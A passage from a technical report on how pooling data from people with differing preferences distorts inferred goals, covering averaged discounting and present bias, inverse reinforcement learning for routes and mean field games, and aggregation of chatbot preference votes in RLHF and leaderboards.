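discount factor from t to t + 1 = (sum of wᵢδᵢᵗ⁺¹) / (sum of wᵢδᵢᵗ)

Here wᵢ is person i's weight. The ratio is an average of the individual discount factors, weighted by wᵢδᵢᵗ. Each period multiplies person i's term by δᵢ, which shrinks the impatient people's share fastest, so the average rises towards the highest discount factor in the group. In the example it rises from 0.70 to 0.90. Any pair of rewards whose ratio lies between the early and late values will produce a reversal, as 10/14, or about 0.71, does here.

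If discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight on a reward t periods away is 1/(1 + t). This is hyperbolic discounting, which psychologists proposed as a description of individuals. Jackson and Yariv warn that an econometrician who averages a population's behaviour may find present bias even if everyone in it is time-consistent.

The same arithmetic applies when governments choose a discount rate for long projects. Martin Weitzman documented disagreement about the right rate in 2001. *Decreasing impatience* (Chambers, Echenique and Miller, 2021) describes his proposed solution as one in which impatience declines with time. Suppose half of the experts favour 1% a year and half favour 7%. Averaging the weights they place on a future payment gives an effective rate of about 4% for a payment next year and 1.7% for one in a century. Averaging is easier to defend if the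 experts are uncertain about a single correct rate, because the average is then an expected value. If people simply have different tastes, there may be no correct rate. *Equilibrium singular dividend control under ambiguity aggregation of heterogeneous discount rates* (2026) finds that a planner who sets dividends for shareholders with different discount rates becomes time-inconsistent even with a simple weighted average.

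Jackson and Yariv's second theorem, in *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), shows that other ways of combining people do not avoid the problem if the composite must satisfy time consistency and unanimity. Unanimity means that if everyone prefers one stream of consumption to another, so does the composite. Any smooth collective utility function that meets both requirements must use one member's discount factor. If no two members share a discount factor, it must also ignore everyone else's preferences.

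The proof starts from a 1960 result by Tjalling Koopmans, which implies that a time-consistent composite must itself discount exponentially. Suppose its discount factor is 0.7, halfway between our two people. Now offer a change that adds 47 to consumption today, takes away 140 next period and adds 100 the period after, with utility proportional to consumption:

- Patient person: 47 − 0.9 × 140 + 0.81 × 100 = +2
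- Impatient person: 47 − 0.5 × 140 + 0.25 × 100 = +2
- Steady composite: 47 − 0.7 × 140 + 0.49 × 100 = −2

Both people want the change, but the composite planner rejects it. The impatient person likes the early gain, and the patient person likes the late one. Such a change exists whenever the composite's discount factor δ differs from every individual's. Adding 1 − γ now, removing 2/δ next period and adding 1/δ² the period after is worth (1 − δᵢ/δ)² − γ to person i and −γ to the composite. The squared term is positive for everyone, so a small enough positive γ leaves them all better off.

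Chambers and colleagues take the geometric mean of the weights, which produces a steady composite. For our two people, its discount factor is a constant 0.67. This composite would also reject the change, at a loss of 1.9. Their rule respects unanimity only for single rewards at single dates, so it does not cover this change, which is a swap across three dates.

Counting votes has a different drawback. Suppose three people with discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 1 vote on three plans. Plan A leaves consumption unchanged. Over the same three periods, plan B changes it by +1, −6 and +6, and plan C changes it by +2, −6 and +3.

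| Value of the plan to someone with a discount factor of | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Two of the three prefer B to A, two prefer C to B, and two prefer A to C. These majority preferences form a cycle, so no single person's ranking of A, B and C could match them.

### Volunteers as planners

Jackson and Yariv also had 60 people at a UCLA laboratory make 38 choices each on behalf of groups of three. The researchers set the group members' discount factors, and nobody waited for anything. Tokens of different colours stood for different dates, so a member with a discount factor of 0.9 received 1 cent for a blue token, 0.9 for a red one and 0.81 for a grey one.

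In one pair of choices, two group members had discount factors of 0.2 and 0.9, and the third got the same amount either way. The planner could give the group 105 tokens at the first date, worth 105 cents to each of the two members. The alternative was 160 tokens at the second date, worth 32 cents to the first member and 144 to the second. The totals are 210 and 176, which favours the earlier date. Delaying both options by one date changes the totals to 116 and 136, which favours waiting. More than a third of the planners switched from the earlier option to the later one when both were delayed.

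Across all the choices of this type, three quarters of the planners were present-biased and only one was consistent, as Jackson and Yariv's *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014) also reports. Just under a third acted as if they cared only about the total, and the rest also disliked inequality. The members were designed to be steady, so the bias came from how the planners combined the members' interests. The experiment is good evidence that people who weigh others' interests do something close to averaging valuations, but it provides little evidence about anyone's own patience.

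### Is the composite really inconsistent?

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that Jackson and Yariv run together three properties:

- Time consistency: what someone plans today for tomorrow, she still prefers tomorrow.
- Time invariance: she ranks future plans in the same way whatever the date on which she does the ranking.
- Stationarity: on any one date, delaying two options equally does not change which she prefers.

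Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. A person who discounts exponentially has all three, so her choices can't show which one matters to her. An average of people with different discount factors isn't stationary, so it can't have both of the other properties. Jackson and Yariv keep time invariance and conclude that the average must be time-inconsistent. Millner and Heal would instead keep consistency by multiplying each person's weight by her discount factor every period.

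In our example, the patient person then has 99.7% of the weight by period ten. The composite values 14 received one period later at about 12.6 and waits, as it had planned.

Millner and Heal argue that this can be fair by imagining twins who inherit a fortune and split it equally. Ada spends hers quickly and Bertha saves. A time-invariant planner who returned ten years later would take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada. Most people would object, since Ada has already had her share. Millner and Heal find invariance more plausible for successive generations, where each new group decides afresh. They also cite a study of household spending by Adams and colleagues, which rejected a single shared discount factor but found considerable support for weights that shift over time.

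Their criticism of the laboratory study seems right. The planners made one-off choices, which can test stationarity but not consistency. A test of consistency would have a planner choose between two streams, give the group the first period's outcome, and then ask the planner to choose again between what remained of each.

The reply creates a problem for anyone inferring individual aims. An analyst who surveys a fresh sample at each date and averages the answers gives patient and impatient people the same weights every time, just as a time-invariant planner would. Today the average answer favours waiting at period ten, but at period ten it favours taking the 10. People therefore seem to have abandoned a plan, though none of them did. Millner and Heal's weights would remove this false impression, but the analyst can't calculate them without already knowing each person's discount factor. Even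 then, the weighted average would soon be almost useless for predicting the impatient person's choices.

### When one person is the mixture

Jackson and Yariv suggest that a present-biased individual may herself be combining motives that differ in patience. Pitis (2023) gives an example in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*. Someone gets 0.5 from a day of play, with a daily discount factor of 0.5, and 0.3 from a day of work, with a daily discount factor of 0.9. Summed over the two motives, playing for ever is worth 1.00, working for ever 3.00, playing today and then working for ever 3.20, and playing for two days and then working for ever 3.18. Her best plan is therefore to play today and start work tomorrow. The same plan is best again tomorrow, so she keeps postponing work and ends up playing for ever, which is the worst of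 the four options.

Judging by her record, she would seem indifferent to work, as would Alice, who kept putting off her tedious task. Pitis's remedy is to multiply each motive's weight by its discount factor as time passes, the same rule that Millner and Heal use for groups. Under this rule, the weights depend on what she has done before, so her current situation alone no longer determines what she should do next.

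### Inferring rewards without assuming steady patience

Most work on IRL assumes exponential discounting. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies other kinds. In its example, a woman can buy a gym membership (reward −1), then exercise (−16), and then enjoy the benefit (30). If she weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + t), the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start. Once she is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so she would rather go home.

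Three people with the same preferences can act differently, depending on how they handle this conflict. A resolute person sticks to her first plan and exercises. A naïve one buys the membership but goes home instead of exercising. A sophisticated one foresees that she wouldn't exercise, so she never buys the membership.

The reverse problem is worse. Suppose another woman enjoys owning a membership, at 1 unit, mildly dislikes exercise, at −1, and gets nothing from being fit. If both women are naïve, buying is worth 1 and exercising −1 to each, so they behave identically even if their choices are partly random. With a steady discount factor of 0.9, the first would exercise and the second would not. Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly every environment that ends after a limited number of steps, even unlimited data on a present-biased person don't pin down her rewards well enough to determine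 what she would do if she discounted steadily. Yet that is probably what most people mean by her long-term goal.

Differences in patience can also help, if the analyst knows which person produced which behaviour. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, assume that several experts share one reward function but have different, unknown discount factors. Each new expert adds more equations than unknowns. In a small test problem with two experts, for every pair of discount factors they tried, some reward function reproduced the behaviour perfectly, but about 40% of those reward functions did badly on new tasks. With three experts, only the true discount factors allowed a perfect fit. The method needs each expert's behaviour separately, so it would not work on a shuffled set of single actions. Its exact form also needs each expert's choice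 probabilities in every situation.

How far ahead one person plans may also vary. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, combine one reward function with several planners with different planning horizons, and weight each planner according to the situation. They tested this on simulated road tasks.

| Share of actions predicted correctly | Crossing a road (52 people) | Overtaking (47 people) |
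|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL | 55% | 63% |
| Foresight fixed within each episode | 62% | 68% |
| Foresight varying with the situation | 65% | 72% |
| Direct imitation, with no reward function | 69% | 79% |

Varying foresight clearly helps, though the last row shows that predictions can be accurate without knowledge of what people want. The planners in the overtaking task looked only 2.4 to 4.8 seconds ahead. *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) studies a planner who makes a new short plan at every step, and shows that beyond a certain point, further observations add no information about the objective. All the objectives that fit the observations then imply the same behavior in situations that are combinations of those already observed, but they can imply different behavior in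 other situations.

### One present-biased person or several steady ones?

Counting choices removes the reversal only if people choose without error. Suppose instead that their choices follow the logit formula used for Harold Zurcher's buses, with all rewards discounted to today. Discounting shrinks the differences in value between distant rewards, so choices between them are more random.

| Chance of choosing to wait for the 14 | 10 available now | 10 available in ten periods |
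|---|---|---|
| Patient person (0.9) | 93% | 71% |
| Impatient person (0.5) | 5% | 50% |
| Equal mixture of the two | 49% | 61% |
| Identical present-biased people (β = 0.82, δ = 0.868) | 49% | 61% |

The last two rows are the same, so these two questions could not distinguish the populations if each person gave only one answer, however many people answered. Asking the same people the first question twice would distinguish them, because 43% of the mixture would wait both times, compared with 24% if everyone were alike and present-biased.

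That would show that people differ, but not whether any of them is present-biased. To find that out, the analyst needs enough answers from one person to estimate her own row of the table. A present-biased person's chance of waiting can cross 50% as the delay grows, while a steady person's moves towards 50% but never crosses it, because 14δ − 10 has the same sign at every delay. Short delays make better tests than long ones because, with the 10 just one period away, the impatient person would wait 18% of the time, which is much easier to tell from a reversal than a chance near 50%.

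Even a clear reversal in one person may have explanations other than present bias. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026) shows that random variation in discounting can also produce reversals. Someone may also prefer immediate rewards because she doubts that later ones will arrive. Ordinary records of behaviour are weak evidence for choosing between these explanations. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, find that exclusion restrictions, such as the cancelled exam, usually identify present bias in principle but give imprecise estimates because they capture reversals poorly.

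It would help to ask people today what they want at period ten, then ask them again when period ten arrives. The analyst could also let them pay now to remove the 10 from their later options. A steady person who expects to stay steady has no reason to pay, while a present-biased person might, but only if she expects to give in.

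## Drivers' routes: learning one reward from a crowd

Pooling data from many people can work well, although averaging a patient person with an impatient one produced a planner who resembled neither. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2024) successfully used 110 million recorded trips to learn what travellers look for in a route. Rawat and Rust believe this is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning to a real problem.

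### What the model learned from 110 million trips

In the model, a situation is a stretch of road and an action is a turn onto the next one. Each stretch has a cost, which depends on its length, surface, speed limit, expected travel time and so on. The reward of a route is minus the sum of its costs, and the trip ends at the traveller's destination. The choice rule is the logit formula again, applied to whole routes:

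P(route) ∝ exp(reward of the route)

Training adjusts the costs to make the routes people took as probable as possible. This is slow on a network of 200 million road segments because the calculation has to consider every possible route. Barnes and colleagues therefore assume that a traveller chooses in this partly random way for a limited number of steps, then takes the lowest-cost route for the rest of the trip, which a standard shortest-path algorithm finds quickly. In tests on nine cities, ten random steps gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than a fully random model. The researchers suggest that people may plan like this too, considering nearby options more carefully than distant ones.

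The reported 16 to 24% improvement is a relative gain in how often the model's best route exactly matches the one the traveller took. The baseline is the fastest route, adjusted by hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. For driving worldwide, exact matches rose from 42.8% of trips to 49.6%, a gain of 16%. For mopeds and scooters in the nine test cities, they rose from 44.8% to 55.6%, a gain of 24%. The model still misses the exact driving route about half the time, although many of its misses are close. The figures don't measure whether travellers arrived sooner or liked the suggested routes better. All the trips come from people who had navigation switched on, so some of them presumably took a road because the app told them to.

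Nearly every one of the full model's 360 million parameters adjusts the reward for a single stretch of road. For driving in the test cities, learning general preferences from road features raised exact matches from 42.7% to 45.5%. Using the road-by-road adjustments instead raised them to 49.3%, and the best combined model reached 50.3%.

An adjustment might represent a pleasant view that the map doesn't record, or a mistake in the map. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. Travellers used the road anyway, so the model learned a large reward for going through the gate. That reward is useful for giving directions, but it isn't evidence that travellers like gates.

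### Why pooling works for routes

The average drive in the data lasted 13 minutes and covered about 100 road segments. Each record runs all the way to the driver's destination, which the model takes as given. This avoids the problem with the 100-day plan, where a snapshot of a random day almost never included the reward.

Most travellers also share a preference for quick, well-surfaced roads, so each trip is evidence about much the same trade-offs, just as each cell was evidence about one shared landscape. But travellers agree only partly. Barnes and colleagues trained a separate model for each region and found that a model did worse outside its own region. They suggest personalised models as future work.

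None of this reveals why anyone is travelling. Suppose a driver can take a route that costs 2 or one that costs 3. The formula gives the first a probability of

exp(−2) / [exp(−2) + exp(−3)] = 73%

Now suppose that arriving is worth W to her. Both routes earn W, so every term gains the same factor exp(W), which cancels. She takes the first route 73% of the time whether she is on her way to buy milk or to see her dying father. In real life her purpose might affect her route, since someone late for a flight will pay a toll that she would normally avoid. But a model with one set of costs for everybody has no way to use that clue. (The researchers also removed trips that contain loops. This makes sense for a navigation app, but it excludes some people who were out driving for its own sake.)

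Her trip may also be one step in a longer plan. A nursing student drives to college several hundred times before she qualifies, but a model trained on single trips treats each drive as complete when she parks.

### When drivers slow each other down

Barnes and colleagues predict travel times from past traffic and treat them as fixed. This is reasonable for one driver, who barely affects the traffic. But all the drivers together create it, and inferring what they want becomes harder when each driver's best choice depends on what the others do.

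Suppose everyone in a town commutes by one of two roads. The first takes θx hours when a share x of the drivers use it, and the second always takes 1 hour. The true value of θ is 1. The first road is quicker as long as anyone is on the second, so selfish drivers all end up on the first road and spend an hour commuting. If half of them used the second road instead, that half would still take an hour, but the others would take 30 minutes, and the average would fall to 45 minutes.

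When everyone is on the first road, nobody can save time by switching alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The even split is the social optimum because it has the lowest average time. It isn't an equilibrium, since anyone on the slow road could save half an hour by switching.

A mean field game extends this idea to a very large population that acts over many periods. All the agents are identical. An agent's reward r(s, a, μ) depends on her own situation s, her action a, and the distribution μ of the whole population over situations, which is called the mean field. She is too small to affect μ herself. Let J(μ, π) be the total reward she expects from following policy π while the population follows the path μ. Then:

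- In a Nash equilibrium, π maximises J(μ, π) with μ held fixed, and μ is the path that results when everyone follows π.
- In a social optimum, π and μ together maximise J(μ, π), among all the pairs in which μ results from everyone following π.

So an individual compares policies against a fixed crowd, while a planner for the whole population lets the crowd change with the policy.

### Treating the crowd as one decision-maker

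Yang, Ye and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Deep Mean Field Games for Modeling Large Population Behavior*, used a mean field game to model how social media users move between topics. They argued that this type of game is equivalent to a decision problem with a single agent. The agent's state is the share of users on each topic, its action is the full table of probabilities with which users switch topics, and its reward is the population's average reward. Ordinary IRL can then infer that average reward. They reported that the resulting model predicted users' activity significantly better than the methods they compared it with.

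This approach is now called population-level IRL. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* that the equivalence holds only when agents cooperate fully. Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026) agree in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*.

The problem lies in one step of the original proof. Let Vⱼ be the value of being on topic j tomorrow. Each user decides where to go today, taking these values as given. Adding up all the users' decisions gives

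maximum of [today's average reward + sum over j of (tomorrow's share on topic j) × Vⱼ]

The proof then replaces the sum with the value of tomorrow's distribution as a whole and treats the result as one agent's problem. But Vⱼ depends on how many people will be on topic j tomorrow. A single user can ignore this because her move makes no difference to the total. An agent who moved the entire crowd would have to account for it, just as a planner for the two roads would count the delay each extra car causes. The users' problem and the single agent's problem therefore have different solutions in general.

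### What two analysts infer about the road

Suppose an analyst sees everyone on the first road and knows that the second takes an hour, but doesn't know θ. She could time the journey to find it, but θ can also stand for things she can't time, such as how much drivers dislike crowded roads.

If she assumes that the crowd minimises its average travel time, she looks for values of θ that put the minimum of

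θx² + (1 − x)

at x = 1. The slope of this expression is 2θx − 1, which must not be positive at x = 1, so she infers that θ is at most 1/2. That excludes the true value, and watching the same roads for longer won't change her answer.

If she models individual drivers instead, her only requirement is that the first road takes no longer than the second when everyone is on it. She infers that θ is at most 1. This range includes the true value and every smaller one.

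If the second road now takes 0.8 hours, drivers spread out until the first road also takes 0.8 hours, which happens when 80% of them are on it. Each analyst can now calculate an exact value for θ. The one who models individuals solves θ × 0.8 = 0.8 and correctly gets θ = 1. The one who assumes cooperation solves 2θ × 0.8 = 0.8 and gets θ = 0.5, which is half the true value.

Checking predictions may not expose the error. If the second road speeds up again, to 0.6 hours, both analysts correctly predict that 60% of drivers will use the first, because the mistaken analyst's wrong θ and wrong theory of behaviour cancel out. The error matters if someone acts on the inferred reward. Suppose the second road takes an hour again and a central system starts routing every car. An operator who believes θ is 0.5 will leave everyone on the first road, where they take an hour each, when the average could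 be 45 minutes.

### Five simulated games

Chen and colleagues proposed an individual-level method to avoid this bias. Both methods look for a reward under which the observed behaviour does at least as well as the alternatives, but they consider different alternatives:

- Population-level: J(observed μ, observed π) − maximum over μ and π of J(μ, π)
- Individual-level: J(observed μ, observed π) − maximum over π of J(observed μ, π)

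Each expression is zero if the observed behaviour is the best available and negative otherwise. The second expression keeps the crowd as the analyst observed it.

The researchers tested the two methods on five simulated games, each with a known reward, 100 agents and 50 time steps. Each method learned a reward from ten plays of a game. The researchers then changed how the agents' actions affected their situations, and calculated how a fully cooperative crowd would behave under the learned reward and under the true one. This resembles handing the learned reward to the central traffic system. A deviation of zero in the table would mean that the crowd behaved identically under both rewards.

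| Game | Agents | Deviation, individual-level | Deviation, population-level | Reward lost, individual-level | Reward lost, population-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investing in product quality | Competing | 0.31 | 1.13 | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| Malware spread | Self-interested | 0.41 | 1.47 | 0.46 | 1.10 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | Competing | 7.09 | 7.55 | 0.70 | 1.06 |
| Virus infection | Cooperating | 1.54 | 1.89 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
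| Going left or right | Cooperating | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

In the first two games, the population-level method's deviation was more than three times the individual-level method's. In rock-paper-scissors, both deviations were large, and the gap between them was small compared with the variation between runs. In the cooperative games, the two methods did about equally well, though the population-level one lost slightly less reward. The individual-level method needed fewer plays, because each play gives it 100 agents' traces but gives the population-level method only one example of the crowd's behaviour. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulated battles between two groups of 64 agents.

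The cooperative results are less reassuring than they look, because in the left-right game an analyst can assume the agents are either selfish or cooperative and still get the right answer. Each agent's cost is the share of agents on the same side, so an even split is both the Nash equilibrium and the social optimum. The equilibrium and the optimum differ in the two-road example. If the drivers cooperated, half would take each road. An analyst who assumed they were selfish would infer that the first road takes an hour with only half the drivers on it, and would conclude that θ is 2, twice the true value.

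A social optimum isn't always a Nash equilibrium, as the two roads show, although Chen and colleagues describe it as a particular kind of Nash equilibrium. Individual-level IRL can therefore go wrong in the opposite direction, and the analyst needs to know how much people care about their effect on others.

### Inferring altruism from behaviour

One could try to infer that too. Suppose a driver gives a weight α to the delay she causes other people, where 0 is selfish and 1 counts their time as much as her own. She is indifferent between the roads when

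(1 + α) × θx = time on the second road

When 80% of drivers take the first road and the second road takes 0.8 hours, we learn only that (1 + α)θ = 1. Selfish drivers on a road with θ = 1 fit this, and so do perfect altruists on a road with θ = 0.5. Varying the second road's travel time doesn't separate α from θ, because they still appear only in this combination. We can separate them by timing the first road, which gives us θ and therefore α.

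Cao, Dayanıklı and Shi (2026), in *Inverse Learning of the Altruism and Cost Level*, study a case where behaviour alone can separate the two unknowns. Their model can represent people who exploit a shared resource, such as a fishery, under a regulator who sets some of the costs. The regulator doesn't know how costly the agents find their labour or how altruistic they are. In equilibrium, each agent's effort at time t is

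effort = k(t) × own state + b(t)

where the state could be the wealth she has taken from the resource. The slope k depends on the labour cost but not on altruism, so it reveals the labour cost. With that known, b reveals the altruism. The regulator must already know the other costs and how effort changes an agent's state.

In a simulation of 100 agents with a true altruism level of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the method recovered it accurately, and the estimates became more precise as the number of rounds rose from 1 to 50. The method also recovered the labour cost to within about two parts in ten billion, which is far more precise than real data would allow. The simulated agents' effort followed the formula exactly, so two agents in different states would have been enough to find the line.

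The method finds k and b by comparing different agents at the same moment, without following any agent over time. Repeated cross-sections would therefore be enough if they recorded each agent's state and effort. But the calculation assumes that everyone has the same labour cost and degree of altruism. Cao and colleagues leave mixed populations to future work, along with data that contain only population totals.

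Suppose half of the drivers on the two roads are selfish and half are perfect altruists. The analyst has timed the first road, so she knows that θ is 1, and the second road takes an hour. The selfish drivers take the first road and the altruists take the second. If the analyst assumes that everyone is equally altruistic, she solves (1 + α) × 0.5 = 1 and gets α = 1. She wrongly concludes that every driver is a perfect altruist.

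She could discover the mistake if the second road became faster. If it took 0.8 hours, 40% of a crowd of perfect altruists would take the first road, but 50% of the mixed crowd would still take it.

Total congestion can be just as misleading about motives. Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, proves that in some road networks a mixture of selfish and altruistic traffic can cause more congestion than entirely selfish traffic. In the class of networks he studies, the worst-case harm is greatest when exactly half of the traffic is altruistic.

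### Learning from the crowd's distribution alone

An analyst with only population-level data can still model the crowd as many agents, each pursuing her own interests. Lambrecht and Laurière (2026) do this in *Bayesian Learning of Parametric Mean Field Games with Common Noise*, where they infer the parameters of a game from the distribution of the population, sometimes observed at only a few points in time. For each candidate set of parameters, they calculate how likely the observed distributions would be in a Nash equilibrium. Solving a new game for every candidate would take too long, so they solve one enlarged game that covers them all.

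They also allow for shocks that affect everybody, such as bad weather. These shocks make the crowd's path random and the calculation harder, but the variation can help identify θ. If the second road always takes an hour, everyone takes the first road whether θ is 0.5 or 1. On days when the first road's usual advantage shrinks, the two values predict different splits between the roads.

In three simulated settings, Lambrecht and Laurière recovered the true parameters from a few observations and did better than an adapted version of Chen's method. They warn that different parameters often produce the same observations, but prove that under certain conditions, all parameters that fit the observations will at least produce the same equilibrium behaviour. These conditions include knowing the rules for how situations change and having data on people's actions as well as their situations.

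### Whose reward is it?

The term "individual-level" refers to the assumption that each agent acts in her own interests. The basic model treats agents as identical and interchangeable, so the method learns the reward of one representative individual and cannot distinguish the aims of particular people. If real people differ, this representative individual is another composite agent.

Alkır and colleagues go further and assume ergodicity. This assumption is convenient for simulated agents who share a policy, but judging by the diary studies, it would fail for many kinds of human behaviour.

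Chen, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables*, relax the assumption that everyone has the same reward. They give each trace a hidden type and train two models together, one that infers the type from the trace and one that gives the reward for each type. To keep the second model from learning a single reward for all types, they favour rewards under which the type can be inferred from the trace. In simulations with several types, their method came close to the true behaviour, while methods that assumed one reward were far off, and the population-level method did worst.

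They also applied the method to a month of taxi records from part of Queens, New York, assuming two types of driver with different preferences about trips. Compared with an earlier pricing model, their prices raised drivers' average profit by 2.3 to 3.4%, or 11 to 16 cents a ride, though drivers served slightly fewer passengers. But they calculated these gains with a profit function that assumed two types, so the gains aren't evidence that New York drivers fall into two types.

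The model also gives each type a separate game, in which drivers respond only to others of the same type. But in Queens, a driver who prefers long trips competes for passengers with drivers who prefer short ones. If she avoids the airport because it is crowded with drivers of the other type, the model may attribute her choice to preference rather than competition.

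## Votes on chatbot answers: one or two comparisons from each person

People who judge chatbot answers leave much shorter records than drivers, whose trips are recorded all the way to their destinations. A typical rater sees two answers to the same prompt, picks the better one and may never vote again. Developers pool these votes to train and rank chatbots, usually fitting a single set of scores to everybody.

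Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks chatbots by public vote, type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and choose between them. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) cites a data set from January 2024 with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. Each user cast fewer than three votes on average, and those votes may well concern different prompts and different models.

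### From votes to scores

The standard way to turn votes into scores is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−c × [u(A) − u(B)]))

Here u(A) is the utility of answer A to the voter, on a scale from 0 to 1. The inverse temperature c measures how reliably people choose the answer they like more. At c = 0 they choose at random, and at very high values they always pick their favourite. With two options, this is the logit formula economists used for Harold Zurcher's engines.

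In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model, which scores each answer, to make the recorded votes as probable as possible. They then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers while keeping it close to its starting version. Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the chatbot to the votes directly, without a separate reward model. Arena's leaderboard fits the same formula with one score per chatbot.

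All three treat disagreement between people as noise, as if one slightly inconsistent person had cast every vote. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) call this person a "mythical user" in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. The mythical user is a composite agent, like those that pooled data have produced throughout this report.

### The winner with the lower average

Suppose c is 4. Of the people comparing answers A and B, 60% prefer A by 0.3 and 40% prefer B by 0.5. B has the higher average utility, because

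0.6 × 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.5 = −0.02

Someone who prefers A by 0.3 votes for it 76.9% of the time, and someone who prefers B by 0.5 votes for A 11.9% of the time. A's share of the vote is therefore

0.6 × 76.9% + 0.4 × 11.9% = 50.9%

so the pooled model scores A above B. More votes only make it more certain of this.

This happens because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens as preferences get stronger. A preference of 0.5 is 1.67 times as strong as one of 0.3, but it moves the chance of voting for A only 1.42 times as far from 50%. According to the lay summary of *The Sign Estimator*, a paper on how to correct this, pooling can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

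If everyone preferred A by 0.009, A would also get 50.9% of the vote, and it really would be better on average. If each person votes once, the data look the same in both cases.

### A ranking by share of votes won

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) had earlier shown that, if every pair of answers is compared equally often, the pooled model's fitted scores rank the answers by their average share of votes against all the others, rather than by average utility. This is equivalent to the Borda count, an old voting rule. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds that DPO also follows the Borda count.

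Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users get 0.1 more utility from other content and the remaining 20% get 0.8 more from hearing about the grant, mentioning it raises average utility by 0.08. But it loses by four votes to one if everyone votes for what they prefer.

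A Borda count can also go wrong when the majority is right about every pair. In the next example, users again always vote for the answer they like more.

| Answer | Utility to 60% of users | Utility to 40% of users | Average utility | Average share of votes won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.0 | 0 | 0.60 | 60% |
| Y | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 70% |
| Z | 0 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 20% |

X beats both Y and Z with 60% of the vote and has by far the highest average. But Y wins every vote against Z, which raises its overall share of the vote above X's, so the pooled model ranks Y first. If the analyst drops Z, X comes first. The order of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers people compared. This matters for Arena, which shows new and highly ranked chatbots more often than others. Gölz and colleagues prove that for some ways of choosing the pairs, there is no limit to how much worse the top-ranked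 chatbot can be than another on the list.

### When every vote is a tie

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average from these votes. Gölz and colleagues measured how much utility can be lost as a result when each person makes only one comparison.

Their construction works as follows. Keep c at 4 and take a long list of answers. A minority of 9.4% values one special answer at 1 and the rest at 0. Everyone else values the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.05. The minority nearly always votes for the special answer, and the majority votes against it only slightly more often than not, so it gets

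9.4% × 0.982 + 90.6% × 0.450 = 50%

of the vote against any rival. The other answers also tie with each other, since nobody prefers one to another. Every pair splits evenly, however many people vote, and the analyst can only guess which answer is special. Yet its average utility is 0.094, about twice the 0.045 of the others.

No method that sees one comparison per person can guarantee more than a certain fraction of the best achievable average. At c = 4 the fraction is a little under a half, and it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/c, because the curve flattens sooner when people choose more reliably. Gölz and colleagues also show that one alternative to RLHF reaches this limit by looking for a mixture of answers that wins at least half the votes, on average, against any other mixture. RLHF does worse, and its losses can grow exponentially with c when the chatbot has to stay close to its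 starting version.

### What a second answer adds

Suppose each person compares the same two answers more than once, and the repeated votes are independent. Let p be each person's chance of choosing A. As with the students' days of study, one vote from everybody gives the average of p, and a second vote adds the average of p², the share who choose A both times.

These averages are the first two moments of the distribution of p. With d votes from each person, the analyst learns only the first d moments, because the probability of any sequence of d votes is a polynomial in p of degree d.

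The following table compares three populations, again with c = 4.

| | 60% prefer A by 0.3, 40% prefer B by 0.5 | Everyone prefers A by 0.009 | 40% prefer A by 0.545, 60% prefer B by 0.276 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's share of single votes | 50.9% | 50.9% | 50.9% |
| Choose A both times | 36.0% | 25.9% | 36.0% |
| Choose each once | 29.7% | 50.0% | 29.7% |
| Choose B both times | 34.2% | 24.1% | 34.2% |
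| Choose A three times out of three | 27.3% | 13.2% | 29.9% |
| A's average advantage | −0.02 | +0.009 | +0.052 |

A second vote from each person distinguishes the population that agrees from the two that are divided, but not the two divided populations from each other, even though B is better on average in one and A in the other. A third vote distinguishes those two, but for any fixed number of votes per person, there are other pairs of populations that can't be told apart.

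The second vote is still worth having because it shows what kind of disagreement there is. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) point out that an even split can arise in three ways: everyone is unsure, half the people firmly prefer each answer, or nobody has a preference and the form made them pick. Anonymous votes show only how the answers split. If the analyst asks the same people twice and they have lasting disagreements, votes from different people will differ more often than two votes from the same person. In the first column of the table, these rates are 50.0% and 29.7%, respectively. If everyone were merely unsure, the two rates would be equal.

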